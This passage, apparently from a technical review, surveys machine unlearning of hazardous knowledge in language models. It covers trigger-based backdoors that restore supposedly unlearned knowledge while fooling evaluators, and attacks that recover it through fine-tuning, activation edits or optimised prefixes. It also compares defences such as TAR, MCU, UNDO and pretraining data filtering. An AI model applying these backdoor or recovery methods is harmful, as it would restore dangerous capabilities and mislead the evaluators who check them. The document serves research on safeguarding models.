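The first term trains the model to forget the material, and the second trains it to keep the same material when the trigger is present. The two terms alone didn't work reliably, because they conflict when prompts with and without the trigger are nearly identical. Shang and colleagues found that the trigger's position made a large difference. It worked best at the start of a prompt, because language models tend to pay disproportionate attention to the first few tokens. An extra training term made the backdoor more reliable.

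The attack was demonstrated with two common unlearning methods, on tests of forgetting books and hazardous knowledge. It requires full access to the model, the data and the training procedure, which a user who can only submit deletion requests doesn't have. The more likely attacker is an insider or a publisher who releases an open-weight model and says it has unlearned something dangerous.

If a trigger can restore a model's unlearned knowledge, an evaluator who asked the model ordinary questions would conclude that the unlearning had worked. Anyone who knows the trigger can bring the knowledge back by typing a few words, whereas a relearning attack would require further training.

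## Recovering dangerous knowledge from models that unlearned it

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to try to recover dangerous knowledge that it has supposedly unlearned. The attacker doesn't need a trigger or an insider. In 2024, several groups of researchers tried this on unlearning methods that had looked successful, and they recovered most of the knowledge.

### The WMDP benchmark

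Most of these tests use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Academics and consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The released set has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

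The public test's questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as an earlier step towards it or one component of a weapon, because publishing real weapons instructions would help attackers. Experts removed anything they considered too sensitive, including 122 biology questions that became a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones.

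Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The claim about low scores assumes that the model is answering as well as it can, which is in doubt after unlearning.

The forget set for biology consists of the scientific papers the questions are based on, and the one for cybersecurity consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set is text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

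### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability on the training data. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set $F$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This quantity has no minimum, since the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. So the method keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and eventually it wrecks the model. Adding a retain term slows the damage.

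*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers another remedy, known as NPO. It adapts direct preference optimisation by keeping only the worse answer of each pair. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compare the current model with the original. NPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

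where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

At the start $r = 1$, so the fraction equals 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the fraction drops to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, so the steps shrink as the model forgets. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fraction stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

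Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from the WMDP team, works on the model's activations. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the activation at a chosen layer for token $t$, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the same activation in the original model. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

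where $u$ is a fixed random vector, $c$ sets its size and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. The first term turns hazardous text into noise inside the model, and the second keeps activations on harmless text where they were. When a prompt touches a hazardous subject, the noise spreads to all the later tokens and the model usually writes gibberish.

An early version of the method, called CUT, lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. SCRUB and SSD, which other researchers had used against data poisoning, left the biology score at 45.2% and 55.2% and lowered the MMLU score more than CUT did.

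Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations did little better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt that extracts the right answer succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger model, but failed on the unlearned version even after 2,500. They saw this as a sign of resilience, but the search covered only one question from each of two subjects, and nobody had adapted the attack to the new unlearning method.

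### Eight tests on a model that forgot Harry Potter

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued for a much wider set of tests. They applied their tests to Who's Harry Potter, a version of Llama-2-7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. Eldan and Russinovich had measured "familiarity" by having GPT-4 judge how well a model continues text about Harry Potter. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

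| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | The unlearning carried over |
| Jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or summaries of the books in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning on excerpts | After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, familiarity came close to the original model's |
| Trivia questions | The unlearned model did about as well as the original, and better on short answers |
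| Reading answers from activations | This worked equally well on both models for easy questions |
| Telling the original model to feign ignorance | Its familiarity fell, but less than with unlearning |
| Related subjects | The model also lost familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films |

The trivia result is the most damaging. Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model on text that replaced the books' special vocabulary with generic words, so a measure that gives higher scores for using that vocabulary was likely to overstate how well their method worked.

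The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the excerpts came from the books themselves, and even a model that had truly forgotten the books would learn something from 8,000 sentences.

### Ten harmless examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by training on harmless text or not training at all. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, one unlearned with NPO and a retain term, and one trained with direct preference optimisation to refuse hazardous questions. Comparing the first two with the third tests whether unlearning is harder to undo than ordinary refusal training.

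The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the parameters | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

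The ten examples came from a retain set of general biology, with no hazardous material. For RMU, they restored

$$\frac{61.6 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} \approx 92\%$$

of the lost accuracy. The same calculation gives 66% for NPO and 80% for refusal training. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered completely.

Removing directions is even stronger evidence, because it leaves the parameters unchanged and so can't teach the model anything. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, estimated the shift that unlearning had introduced at each layer, and cancelled it while the model ran. This raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the two scores are indistinguishable. RMU seems to have removed none of the knowledge these questions test.

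Łucki and colleagues found the optimised prefix by adapting the automated search that had failed in the WMDP paper. RMU's noise makes the standard search fail, so they changed its objective. They tuned one prefix for the RMU model on only six questions, and it raised accuracy across the whole biology test.

These scores probably exaggerate what a user could get from the attacked models. With some of the best prefixes, the RMU model picked the right options but still couldn't hold a coherent conversation. The ten examples were general biology, so calling them "unrelated", as the paper does, is generous. For the NPO and refusal models, the examples had the same multiple-choice format as the test, so part of the recovery may come from relearning how to answer such questions. Neither objection applies to the 64.7% figure.

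NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. It also reduced general knowledge more than RMU, the other unlearning method. MMLU scores fell from 58.1% to 52.1% with NPO and to 57.1% with RMU.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Suppose the recipe assistant has unlearned the birth years of 500 cooks. An attacker looks up 400 of them, trains the assistant on those, and asks about the other 100. One cook's birth year can't be inferred from another's, so an assistant that had really lost all 500 could only guess. If it answers correctly, the missing years must still have been in its parameters after the unlearning.

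Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test on this idea. The developer unlearns two sets of independent facts, $T$ and $V$. The attacker then retrains the model on $T$, and the score is the model's accuracy on $V$. Because the facts are independent, retraining on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$, however long it lasts. But it can undo whatever makes the model withhold its answers, and since the developer treated both sets the same way, this should restore its answers on $V$ as well.

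The test looks for a strict kind of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned model, full removal means that their mutual information is zero:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

If a model has fully unlearned a fact, reading every parameter would not help someone predict it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had fully unlearned the date would have the same parameters, apart from differences caused by randomness in training.

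Deeb and Roger tested unlearning in Llama 3 8B on the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. They unlearned with RMU, with gradient ascent plus a retain term, and by training on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. To calculate the recovery rate, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on those 157 facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

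Deeb and Roger ran a control to check that $V$ can't be inferred from $T$. They made up names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and trained it on one part. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that gap is probably luck, since they tried several settings and kept the best.

The recovery rate isn't adjusted for guessing, so it is a little too high. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, but a model that only guessed would already have a recovery rate of 42%. Measured from the guessing level, the model would still have recovered about 80% of the knowledge.

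Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back the event dates.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate for these birthdays below 35%, not far above guessing, but RMU failed again. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust benchmarks like TOFU, in which a model learns about invented authors through fine-tuning and then unlearns some of them. The result also suggests that poison from fine-tuning data may be easier to unlearn than poison from a pretraining corpus.

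A model could pass this test and still contain the facts, for example if each one was hidden in a different place. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as writing code to exploit a security flaw.

### Why harmless training revives forgotten material

Hu, Fu and colleagues called this effect benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). In their experiments, training an unlearned model on public medical articles led it to produce harmful knowledge about bioweapons, and training another on general information about Harry Potter led it to recite passages from the novels. The natural explanation is that the knowledge returns because the training text covers a related topic. A later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this, because text closer to the forgotten topic restored more knowledge.

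*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR's datasets differ in size, so training for one pass through each gives the model more updates on the larger ones. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

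When a model relearns forgotten knowledge, training data that shares syntax with the test questions may help more than data on the same subject. In an experiment on TOFU, a model unlearned ten invented authors, and the test asked for their full names. One relearning set contained other facts about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. The second set restored far more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested.

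The forgotten answers all followed a pattern like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had mostly suppressed this pattern. When the researchers supplied the opening words, a model that seemed to have forgotten the name completed the sentence correctly about 90% of the time. Training on other sentences of the same form restores the pattern, and the name with it. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the model suppress the names too, and with enough unlearning steps they no longer came back.

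This is convincing for TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform, but the evidence on hazardous knowledge is much thinner. Yoon and colleagues took a forgotten passage about ACE, an enzyme that regulates blood pressure, and replaced its key terms with nonsense such as "thunder sextile". Fine-tuning on the altered passage almost fully restored the answers to five questions. However, that passage still names ACE and its two human forms, so it shares the original's topic as well as its sentence structure.

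Topic and syntax may both matter for the same reason. By the approximation used earlier for backdoors, a step of harmless training makes the forgotten text more likely when the gradients for the two texts point in similar directions, so any resemblance that aligns the gradients should help bring the text back. Yoon and colleagues measured this alignment and found that it was better for sentences of the same form. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) develops a similar account for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. A link can't be reworded, so the remedy that worked on TOFU can't be used there.

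For RMU, a simpler explanation may be enough. If RMU suppresses all the forgotten knowledge through a single mechanism, training that reverses this mechanism would restore everything at once. The success of removing directions supports this explanation. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also supports it, having tested related methods and found that fine-tuning on biology also restored cybersecurity knowledge. Neither topic nor syntax explains that result very well. But in the same tests, fine-tuning on samples unrelated to the forgotten material failed to restore it, so harmless training doesn't always reverse the mechanism. The right explanation probably depends on the unlearning method.

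### Models behind a service

Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps the model on its own servers, where users can't edit activations, delete parameters or retrain the model by themselves. If the company lets customers fine-tune a copy, it can run the unlearning again before putting the copy into service. It can also offer the original model to vetted virologists and security professionals. Li and colleagues never claimed that unlearning would protect a model whose parameters are public, so the attacks on parameters and activations don't refute their argument.

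The best recent evidence on recovering unlearned knowledge comes from *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, by Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026). They tested five unlearning methods with three attacks that require no fine-tuning. Two need only a conversation with the model, and the third needs the model's parameters to compute a prefix. They also had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions on subjects close to those of the hazardous questions. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B on biology. Before unlearning, the model scored 69% on the hazardous questions and 100% on the safe ones.

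| Method | No attack | Better of two conversational attacks | Attack using the parameters | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM (makes the model answer like a novice) | 33.2% | 25.9% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO (NPO without the original model as reference) | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad (limits interference with retained knowledge) | 27.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 38% |

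The conversational attacks recovered nothing here, which supports the case for unlearning in models offered only through a service. But on Zephyr-7B, one of these attacks raised ELM's score from 26.6% to 54.1%. Some of the failures may also be weak evidence of what the models know. Three of the five models got exactly the same score under both conversational attacks, possibly because they gave the same letter for every question, and an attack that avoided this might do better.

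RMU looks almost immune to the attack in the table, but the model also lost the ability to answer ordinary questions about microbiology. Its score on the safe questions fell from 100% to roughly the level of guessing, and its MMLU score fell from 60% to 40%. On Zephyr-7B, RMU did less damage and the attack reached 36.4%. Łucki and colleagues had already reached 53.9% on the same public model with the same type of attack, so the results of Diamant and colleagues shouldn't be read as an upper limit.

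Other work also suggests limits to the protection that a service offers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that adding filler text before a question can restore unlearned capabilities, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) examines how an outsider could find out what a model was meant to forget. A company that sells fine-tuning can reject data on dangerous topics, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless sentences with the right structure would be much harder to screen.

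Unlearning still seems worth considering as one layer of protection for a hosted model, alongside refusals and filters. It stops some attacks that are carried out only through conversation, and the company can redo the unlearning when a better method appears. That protection would largely disappear if somebody stole or published the model's parameters.

### Newer unlearning methods

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, distinguishes between suppressing an answer, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. None of the methods reviewed achieves true forgetting.

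Methods published since then haven't clearly changed this. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that beat seven others in a test of forgetting invented authors, but it did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set. Because that set contains the forgotten answers, the result doesn't show whether the model recovered them or learned them again. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a lower WMDP score than RMU's and a slightly higher MMLU score, but RMU also looked successful on these two measures in 2024.

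*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong resistance to relearning, but only for toxic language in models of at most 2 billion parameters. Hazardous scientific knowledge in a larger model may be much harder to erase.

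## Unlearning and data filtering built to withstand retraining

With enough text and computing power, an attacker can teach an open-weight model almost anything, including things it never knew. At best, a developer can make recovering unlearned knowledge take as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. Ordinary unlearning falls far short of this, since training on ten harmless examples can undo most of it. Some researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse, while others have tried to keep the knowledge out of the released parameters.

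### Training against the worst small change

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters that still work well after a small change. For unlearning, the model should still have forgotten the material after the worst small change an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta; F)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R)\right].$$

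Here $\delta$ is the change to the parameters and $\rho$ limits its size. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget term, a small change raises that term by about $g\cdot\delta$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$. The inner maximum is therefore roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F)+\rho\lVert g\rVert.$$

The second part penalises steep slopes, so the first steps of a relearning attack should undo less of the unlearning. But the penalty covers only a small neighbourhood of $\theta$, and an attacker can keep training until the model is far outside it.

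Fan and colleagues report that SAM made unlearning significantly more robust to relearning and jailbreaks. But Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that this protection weakened considerably when they extended the relearning attack to 500 steps.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) prepares for larger changes by simulating whole fine-tuning attacks during training. It comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the parameters after attack $A$, TAR minimises

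$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the model still performs badly on hazardous material after the attack. The attacker in Zhan and colleagues' work used much the same idea to make a backdoor survive a developer's fine-tuning.

In TAR, the developer starts with an ordinary unlearned model, runs simulated attacks of 64 steps each, and adjusts the starting parameters to make the attacks fail. The developer repeats this for 750 rounds. Calculating exactly how each starting parameter affects the result of 64 steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters. It computes the gradient at the shifted parameters and uses it to update the unshifted ones.

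Tamirisa and colleagues found that the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ worked much better when it trained the model to stay uncertain about hazardous text after an attack than when it maximized the attacker's training loss. With the second approach, which is the more obvious one, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy after those attacks on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

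| Subject | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

This was a large improvement, but TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. An attacker who has the parameters can also try all 26 attacks and keep the best result, rather than settle for an average one. TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a few parameters, and against some learning rates that its training hadn't included. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers could easily patch such weaknesses, but developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

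*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues, December 2024) showed that small changes to the attacker's training setup could undo safeguards of this kind. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues cite this work as one reason they left TAR out of their comparisons. They add that TAR took a lot of compute to run, made models write less fluently and damaged unrelated abilities.

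An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked safeguarded open-weight models with well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning, and raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Changing what relearning doesn't restore

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the changes made by unlearning are reversed by relearning. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less of the change in the minor directions.

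They derive an approximate formula for this. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in direction $k$, the share of the change that $T$ steps of relearning reverse is

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack lasts long enough to reverse 95% of the change in one direction, so that $c\,\sigma_k^2T\approx 3$. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only $1-e^{-0.03}\approx 3\%$. By this formula, an attacker could still reverse the change by training a hundred times as long. Xiao and colleagues argue that even this would fail, because different training examples pull the model in conflicting minor directions and mostly cancel out. Both arguments assume that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its parameters.

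Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the directions with the most variance. The loss then mostly rewards changes in the remaining directions.

They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and measures accuracy on the rest. The table includes two other methods. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers as different as possible from the originals. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters common directions out of each parameter update.

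| Method | Cybersecurity before attack | Cybersecurity after | Biology before attack | Biology after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The result in the last row is impressive, especially because the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point from 65.1%. But most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU barely helped when added to RMU alone. The biology test had only about 29 held-out questions, so a single question could account for the 3.3 points that MCU added there. The improvement is more credible because it also appeared in Gemma and Qwen models.

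Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent, but their results don't clearly favour MCU. Less knowledge was recovered after SAM than after MCU in six of 12 direct comparisons. That count is uncertain because an identical row of SAM results appears under two datasets and is probably a mistake in one of them.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed against their defence, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy rose only to 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They describe this attacker as strictly stronger than the usual one, yet the usual attack recovered more cybersecurity knowledge. The attacker also needs a copy of the original model, and anyone with one would already have the knowledge.

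Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, kept the usual unlearning losses and changed how the optimiser uses them. Standard optimisers scale each parameter separately, although the parameters work together in matrices. If the gradient for a matrix $W$ has the singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, a spectral update is

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^{\top}.$$

Dropping $\Sigma$ gives every direction in the gradient the same weight, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long, so the method uses faster approximations.

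In the relearning test, the model first unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, and the attacker then trained it on a random tenth of the forgotten data. Spectral updates made the rest of that data harder to extract afterwards for all three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO and RMU. The model unlearned with spectral NPO stayed close to one that had never seen those authors. However, the test used facts learned through fine-tuning, which may be easier to erase. Spectral updates also lowered scores on hazardous biology, with NPO's falling from 51.2% to 40.9%, but Choi and colleagues measured these scores without a relearning attack.

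### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model can behave as if it had forgotten something and still relearn it quickly. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data is therefore not enough to make unlearning withstand retraining.

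A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. This suggested unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. If the teacher has unlearned Korean, the student can learn English from its outputs but very little Korean. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's parameters, where Korean may still be hidden. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, such students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, although they did less well when the teacher's own unlearning was poor.

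Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and uses distillation to repair it. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model and $N$ is random noise, the damaged copy is

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each parameter shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage makes relearning harder but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted.

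The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. They had also set $\alpha$ to 0.25, and in the arithmetic experiments the benefit became substantial only at 0.55 or more. A company with the original training data could do better, but would need much more computing.

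Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to their costs.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues removed the hazardous text before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

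The filter first looks for 6,178 terms that are common in papers related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass. The stronger version of the filter discards all the others. The more selective version uses a small language model to classify them, although O'Brien and colleagues used this version only for the last 50 billion tokens of training. In a test, the term list caught about 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The stronger version therefore removed a lot of ordinary biology as part of the 8.4% of the main corpus it discarded, though the trained model's general abilities hardly changed.

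This is an easier job than filtering out poison, because the people who write virology papers aren't trying to evade the filter.

The filtered models still scored about 40% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a score of 40% doesn't require knowledge of biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered one 43.2%. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

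Because of these shortcuts, a model that knows no hazardous biology could score well above 25% on this benchmark. In other results on the benchmark too, some of the accuracy that returns after an attack may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. That skill can't explain a recovery to the original model's full score, such as the one Łucki and colleagues achieved against RMU.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

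The attackers fine-tuned the models on two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, disrupts the activations for hazardous text. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

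O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards. Counting steps exaggerates the difference, because the number of examples per step varies between attacks. Their attack processed $10{,}000\times 16=160{,}000$ examples. The longest attack on TAR had 500 steps and the largest batch had 128 examples, so an attack could have processed up to 64,000. The new attack may therefore have processed only 2.5 times as many examples, though it was still more extensive than any of the ten attacks O'Brien and colleagues compared it with.

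The models were also weak by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science it has learned, and experiments at this size can't rule that out.

### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This matters for agents that can search the web, though a person who can find the right paper may not need the model to interpret it.

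Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But when the attackers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

Filtering also seems better at removing facts than at changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a series of harmful examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that complying takes no specialised knowledge, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text. A fact about a particular virus, by contrast, may appear in only a few documents.

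O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, hoping it would make the real facts harder to learn. Adding this text did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

A developer who wants to keep the hazardous text in the training data can try to confine what the model learns from it to one part of the network. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets selected training data update only that part. The developer can delete it before releasing the model, and could keep the complete version for vetted researchers. As with filtering, the developer has to plan for this before training.

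### What each approach costs

| Approach | Cost to the developer | Attacks it faced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 750 rounds of simulated attacks and 10.6 points of general accuracy | Up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of 500 steps | Small changes to the attack |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | A short fine-tuning run and about half a point on MMLU for the two WMDP subjects | 100 passes through related facts, and an attack on the activations | Small tests of narrow facts |
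| Spectral updates | A different optimiser | Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten data | Relearning test used only invented authors |
| UNDO | 60% to 80% of retraining in small models | 500 steps in small models, and seven attacks on a larger one | Lost general ability in the larger model |
| Filtering before pretraining | Under 1% of the training computation, and some useful text | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Information in the prompt |

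For a developer who hasn't started training, filtering seems to give the most protection for the computing it requires. The figure of under 1% counts arithmetic operations, but filtering took a much larger share of processor time. It used 80 processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. That is still modest for the protection it gives. A developer who decides to filter after pretraining has to train the whole model again, which makes distillation more attractive.

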